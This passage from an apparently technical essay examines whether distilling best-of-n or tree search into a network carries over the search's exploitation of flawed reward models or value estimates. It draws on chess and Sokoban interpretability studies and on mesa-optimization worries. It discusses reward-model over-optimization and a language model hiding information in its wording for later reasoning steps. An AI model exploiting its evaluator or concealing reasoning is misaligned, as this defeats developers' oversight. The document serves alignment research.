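where π is the original model and u(y) the answer's rank. Only the rank matters, so an answer with an absurdly high score gets no more weight than one that narrowly beats all the others. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their method more robust to exploitation than ordinary RL. It should help if a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate training. But an overrated answer that ranks first still gets the largest boost, and run-time best-of-n ignores the size of the scores in the same way.

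The most direct form of distillation trains the network to imitate the answers that best-of-n chose, much as AlphaZero's policy head imitates the search's visit counts. Amini and colleagues found that this could not combine high scores with a low KL. They instead let the network write its own answers and adjusted it according to how highly those answers ranked. Sessa and colleagues used equal parts of imitation and this second kind of training, and found that imitation alone raised the answers' ranks noticeably less.

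In these methods, the reward model also scores new answers that the network writes during training. If one of those answers fools the reward model, training makes the network more likely to write it, even though no search selected it. This weakens the argument that a distilled policy can inherit little beyond the errors its training search found.

The evidence on quality is limited. Amini and colleagues distilled best-of-n into a model that summarizes Reddit posts, using n = 100 and a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model. They then judged the summaries with a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Run-time best-of-n had the highest average score at each of the four sampling temperatures they tried (higher temperatures make word choices more random). The distilled model came closest to it, scoring higher than ordinary RL at the two lower temperatures and about the same as ordinary RL at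 the two higher ones.

If run-time selection had mostly exploited the smaller reward model, we would expect the larger one to rate the selected summaries poorly, and it didn't. Distillation also didn't remove enough errors for the distilled model to outperform the search. But the two reward models belong to the same family and serve the same task, so they probably share errors that comparing them wouldn't reveal. In one example from the paper, the best-of-n summary scored 9.18 and the distilled model's scored 6.79. The best-of-n summary was 37 words long, while the three others were between 16 and 19. The extra length may have made it more informative, or both reward models may simply score longer summaries higher.

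Sessa and colleagues plotted their method's progress by reward-model score and KL. They also reported that a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with their method outperformed a comparable Mistral model on safety and following instructions. That is a better test of quality than the plots, but it compares two different models instead of comparing a distilled model with the search it was distilled from.

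In their main experiments, neither group compared distillation with run-time selection on a gold score while increasing n past the point where quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues' setup would allow this comparison. Researchers could distil best-of-n at several values of n, then compare each network's gold score with that of run-time selection at the same proxy score. If a distilled network had the higher gold score, it would have lost more of the errors than of the improvements.

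Repeated distillation raises a further problem because it compounds the selection. The best of two answers from a model that already gives best-of-two answers is equivalent to the best of four. After ten exact rounds, the network gives the best of 1,024, although no single search compared more than two. Sessa and colleagues use this effect deliberately, and their method closely matches the compounding argument for inheritance. On a summarization task, the scores of networks distilled once levelled off, while those of the repeatedly distilled network kept rising along nearly the same curve of score against KL. Developers don't have to choose n in advance, which is convenient, but n also limited the optimization. With a frozen reward model, they therefore need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

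### Choosing at every step

Many systems for mathematics and reasoning search over the steps of an answer. They propose several next steps, score them with a learned model (often called a process reward model), continue from the best ones, and train the language model on the results. AlphaProof and Reap work broadly like this, but they use a formal checker to select which finished proofs to train on.

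Choosing at every step can move a model much further than choosing among finished answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* also covers a version of best-of-n that selects one block of text at a time, and bounds its KL by the expected number of blocks multiplied by the single-choice bound. With 20 blocks and 4 candidates for each, the bound is 20 × 0.636, or about 12.7. Choosing among 4 complete answers requires generating about the same amount of text, but its bound is only 0.636. A developer would need to draw about 900,000 complete answers to reach a bound of 12.7.

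These are upper bounds, so a stepwise search may move the model less in practice. But if the step scorer has a consistent error, such as overrating steps that sound confident, the search has twenty chances to exploit it, and each choice affects the text that is scored next. We therefore expect over-optimization with far fewer candidates. Checking final answers corrects some of this by removing solutions with wrong final answers, but a solution can contain an unsound step and still reach the right one.

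Some researchers distil only the solution that the search chose, while others write out the search itself as text. *ASTRO* (2025), for example, trains a language model on natural-language records of tree search that include reflection and backtracking. These records contain the search's comparisons as well as its choices, so a model trained on them could learn the evaluator's mistaken reasons as well as its mistaken moves.

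### Self-Play Search Distillation

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) takes its search records from board games. The researchers trained a small MuZero-style program by self-play for each of four games: Connect 4, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. Each program then played both sides of new games, running 50 simulations per move. For every recorded position, software turned the search into a short written explanation that covers the chosen move, up to one alternative and up to one reply by the opponent, and ends by stating the chosen move. About a fifth of the training examples are instead questions about the position itself, such as which moves are legal.

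The researchers trained language models on these records in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the explanation. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own response without seeing the explanation, and learns to match the next-word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that sees the explanation. At test time, the model receives only the question.

Self-distillation raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks. The model's win rate in 15 games outside the training set rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning helped less, raising the mathematics average to 30.3 and the win rate to 20 per cent, and it made the model play more illegal moves than before.

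To see how much the search contributed, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the self-distillation with moves from a simple rule-based program that does no search. The table compares the results.

| Model | Mathematics: before | Rule-based moves | Search records | Game wins: before | Rule-based moves | Search records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
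| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule-based program alone produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 gained in games. The remaining gains may come from the search, but they are small, and the other models gained little or nothing in mathematics from either the program or the search. The game results also need some caution because the paper gives Qwen3-4B-Base a win rate of 45 per cent but a score of 39.9 per cent when each draw counts as half a win. Over the same games, that score could not be lower than the win rate, so the two figures must come from different averages or different sets of games.

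Before a record becomes training data, software restores the position, recomputes the legal moves and replays every move in the explanation. It rejects the record if the position doesn't match or the chosen move is illegal, and drops any alternative or reply that fails these checks. The explanation can mention a win, loss or draw only if the replayed moves reach the end of the game. This keeps the language model from learning from invented moves or consequences.

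The replay doesn't check whether the chosen move was good. The search chooses the move by visit count, which depends on the program's own value estimates. The explanation compares the chosen move with the alternative if the search, using the same estimates, scores the chosen move at least 0.05 higher, or if replay shows that it leads to a better final result. The text never includes the scores. If the program overrates a move in the middle of a game, the move is still legal and its immediate consequences are real, so the record passes the replay check. The language model then learns to prefer the move, with an accurate description of the board as support.

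Self-play results corrected the programs' values during training, but the programs stayed fixed while they generated the data. Each recorded game also began with up to eight random moves, to make the positions more varied. Some of those positions may have been rare in self-play, and value estimates are least reliable on such positions.

Molfetta and colleagues found that language models won more often when they chose moves that a fresh search rated highly. The value estimates are therefore useful on average, but they could still be wrong in some kinds of position. Neither the mathematics benchmarks nor games with different rules can reveal such errors. A direct test would use the training games. Connect 4 is solved, so researchers could compare each recorded move with perfect play, find the positions where the search chose a losing move, and check whether the trained language model makes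 the same mistake there and in similar positions that the search never visited.

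## Whether a distilled policy still searches inside the network

The argument that distillation protects a policy is weaker if the network learned to search while imitating a search. To exploit an evaluator by searching internally, a network would have to represent several candidate plans, score each one, and choose based on the scores. Looking ahead along one line is not enough. A chess player who sees that a sacrifice forces mate has looked ahead, but if she considered nothing else, she compared no scores, so the optimizer's curse does not arise.

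Researchers look for these abilities in two ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only a correlation, so the network may not use the information. Researchers can also change the activity and check whether the network's choice changes.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that trains much as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of its networks without the search. The network is a distilled policy because it learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between them through attention heads, which determine which squares each square draws on. The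 researchers could therefore look for signs of a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and keeps about 22,500 that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version does not. It pairs each position with an altered copy, for example one with a piece removed, chosen so that the change affects Leela strongly and the weaker network very little. It then runs Leela on the original position but replaces its activations on one square with those from the altered copy.

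Replacing the layer 10 activity of the square where the player's follow-up move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

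The interventions show that Leela uses look-ahead on difficult puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and say they did not test whether Leela compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to that test. Cruz found traces of moves as far as the seventh in a line, counting both sides' moves, although the probe was much less accurate at that distance. Cruz then selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and was confident about how both lines would continue. Disturbing the follow-up move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other.

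This intervention is good evidence that Leela represents both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. Because probabilities add up to one, if disturbing line B lowers its probability, line A's rises even if the network evaluated the two separately. The main attention head did seem to process each line independently in these puzzles. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

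Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network's computation into features that people could often interpret, then switched features off to see which supported each candidate move. They found largely parallel pathways for different moves. In one position White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They traced this to features that put too much weight on defence.

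Leela's output layer computes a number for every move from the squares where it starts and ends, so the network would probably develop parallel pathways whether or not it searched. The network favors the move with the highest number, but the numbers may only predict how often a search would choose each move. The network could exploit an evaluator by searching only if its numbers depended on its estimates of how good the outcomes are.

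### Solutions that Leela works out and then discards

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) provides the best evidence on that point. Using the same network as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela would have chosen the solution at an intermediate layer but did not choose it in the final output.

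Leela's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 2,068 of them, the solution was still the top move at the second-to-last layer, and the follow-up move's square clearly influenced the output. The last layers then replaced the solution, usually with a quiet move. Cutting the link that Jenner and colleagues had found displaced the solution as the top move in 29.9 per cent of these 2,068 puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when the researchers cut all the head's other links instead. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

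The value head rated the position after the solution above the position after Leela's chosen move in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles. Even a search one move deep using those ratings would nearly always have found the solution, so Leela's policy was not choosing moves that way.

The value head's estimates for the puzzle positions support the same conclusion. The average winning chance was 21.6 per cent before the solution and 75.6 per cent after it. If the network had compared its moves internally and assumed the best one, the first figure should have been close to the second. Instead it was close to 23.0 per cent, the average over all moves weighted by the policy's probabilities. This evidence is correlational and doesn't rule out every internal search. The value head evaluated the later position only as a new input, so the network might still search internally with a less accurate score.

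Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training search would have taught the policy these mistakes. They ran the search on every puzzle, with a median of 861 visits, and on average 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the solution. The policy's mistakes therefore came from poor generalization, not from copying a search misled by its evaluator. The positions probably never occurred in training, and the policy seems to have applied to them a preference for safe moves that suits ordinary games. The full engine found only 53.7 per cent of the solutions with 8 visits but 97.8 per cent with 800.

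The search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, mostly because the value head rated the winning position as lost. If positions like these had appeared in training, the policy would have learned the value head's mistake.

### Strong chess without a tree search

Playing strength alone does not show whether a network searches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), their 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, an online chess site. That rating depends on the opponents. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski note that the same network scored 2299 in a tournament of chess engines.

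Ruoss and colleagues' player looks only one move ahead, scoring each legal move with a learned value function and playing the highest-scoring one. A player without a tree search can therefore still exploit its evaluator. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the network might also look ahead internally, because it resembles Leela in design and strength.

Finding a strong move does not by itself show that a network searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds a famous long king walk by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. A human needs foresight to find it, but a network might find it by recognizing a pattern. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates the quality of a player's moves from evidence about how the player found them.

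Miłosz and colleagues trained a recent Leela network further through self-play without search. They rewarded it for game results and penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. After about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In 71 per cent of the puzzles that the original network failed, the solution was its second choice. The training recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent.

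These gains don't require a new ability to search, since the network mostly reordered moves it already rated highly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains, but its playing strength fell by about 260 Elo points.

### Planning in networks that never imitated a search

Leela's look-ahead might have come from copying a search, but imitation isn't necessary for planning. Researchers have studied networks that learned the game Sokoban from rewards, with no search to imitate. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

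Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find plans inside a model-free network and changed its behavior by intervening on those plans. The network's planning method resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before acting.

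In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affected them. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and training rewarded this. They also extended the network to levels much larger than those it had trained on.

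The later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the network finds routes. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, using learned weights that encode how each action changes a position. Negative values at obstacles act as a crude score by discouraging blocked routes, but they indicate only whether a route is possible. To exploit an evaluator, the network would also have to rank possible routes by estimates that could be wrong.

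| Study | Several plans | A score for each plan | Choice depends on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | One line, by intervention and probe | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruz, Leela | Two lines, by intervention | Not isolated | Suggested by intervention, but comparison not separated from the output step |
| Lin, Jin and colleagues, Leela | Parallel pathways, by intervention | Features that favour or oppose moves, by intervention | Not separated from the output step |
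| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | One line, by intervention | Value head's ratings, from separate runs | Correlation points against it |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Plans, by probe and intervention | Suggested by the resemblance to search | Plans affect actions, by intervention |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Routes, from the network's weights | Obstacles suppress routes | Not separated from the effect of the plan itself |

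Ruoss and colleagues' player is not in the table because its scores and choice can be seen without looking inside the network.

### The worry about learned optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself runs an optimization process. Their main concern was that the network might optimize for something other than its training objective. If a distilled policy were a mesa-optimizer, correcting the original evaluator might not correct the score the policy uses internally. The correction would reach that score only through new training targets, and only in the kinds of situation those targets cover.

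In his post for Conjecture, Millidge adds that people could overestimate how safe such a system is and underestimate how well it can act in unfamiliar situations. He doubts that a network with a fixed number of steps could run a powerful search, and the Leela results are compatible with this, since the look-ahead weakens after a few moves. The Sokoban networks do not have the same limit because they are recurrent, carrying their internal state from one step to the next.

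One reader of the post worried less about existing networks than about where development was heading. Developers want systems that optimize, for the same reasons they want general AI, and the reader expected them to eventually learn how to build them. Another expected people to build the optimizer outside the network, as a program that repeatedly calls a language model to propose and carry out plans. Such a system could exploit an evaluator even if the language model never searched internally.

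### Reasoning written out step by step

A language model that writes out its reasoning can also search in the text, by listing several approaches, assessing each one and choosing. Millidge described this kind of reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization. One reader noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 wrote better programs when it planned first, and inferred that it was using the text to do planning it couldn't do internally. An operator can let such a model reason for longer, so it lacks the protection that a Go policy gets from its limited computation.

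The text makes it easier to test for search, because researchers can change the written assessment of one approach, let the model continue, and see whether its choice changes. But the text may not show everything the model uses. Millidge pointed out that a model could hide information in its wording for later steps to use.

Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with a common way of training reasoning models, in which the model writes several independent solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Both methods distil the results of a search into the model. Leela's tree search can find that a neglected move leads to a good position and spend more visits there, whereas independent attempts find a solution only as often as the model already writes it. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that this way of training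 reasoning models would seldom correct a mistaken preference like Leela's excessive caution, though they did not test this.

### A test with a planted error

The studies so far looked for planning. To test whether internal search exploits an evaluator, researchers could train a chess policy on a search whose frozen evaluator overrates some recognizable feature, such as a knight in the corner. They would keep certain endgames out of the training data, then give the policy a choice in those endgames between a sound line and one that reaches the overrated feature several moves later.

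If the policy only copied particular choices, it should show no consistent preference for the line leading to the corner. If it shares the evaluator's blind spot, it should favour moves that put the knight in the corner immediately. If it searches internally, it should start moving the knight towards the corner from further away.

Habit could produce the same behaviour, since the training search would often have steered knights towards corners. The researchers would therefore have to find the network's internal score for the end of each line, lower the score of the overrated one, and see whether the policy switched to the sound line. They could also give a recurrent network more computation before each move. If it then chose the overrated line more often, its exploitation would be growing with search, as it does in an external planner.

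### What the findings mean for each kind of inheritance

A policy can copy a search's particular bad choices without searching itself, so none of these results rule out such copying. Look-ahead like Leela's should make copying somewhat easier by letting the network predict more of the search's errors, especially when the overrated position is only a few moves away.

A shared blind spot also needs no internal search, but look-ahead could extend its effects by letting a policy steer towards a class of positions it misjudges before they appear on the board. The discarded solutions are a different problem, because Leela's value head usually judged the winning position correctly once it was on the board, but neither the value head nor the policy head recognized the win one move earlier.

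The evidence for search inside the network is weaker for Leela than for the Sokoban networks. Leela represents several lines, but nobody has shown that it chooses between them by scoring their outcomes, and its choices often contradict its own value head. The Sokoban networks build plans that control their actions, and they plan better with more time. If a developer distils a search into a recurrent network, or into a language model that can reason at length, the lack of a separate search program is a poor reason to expect protection from the exploitation of value estimates.
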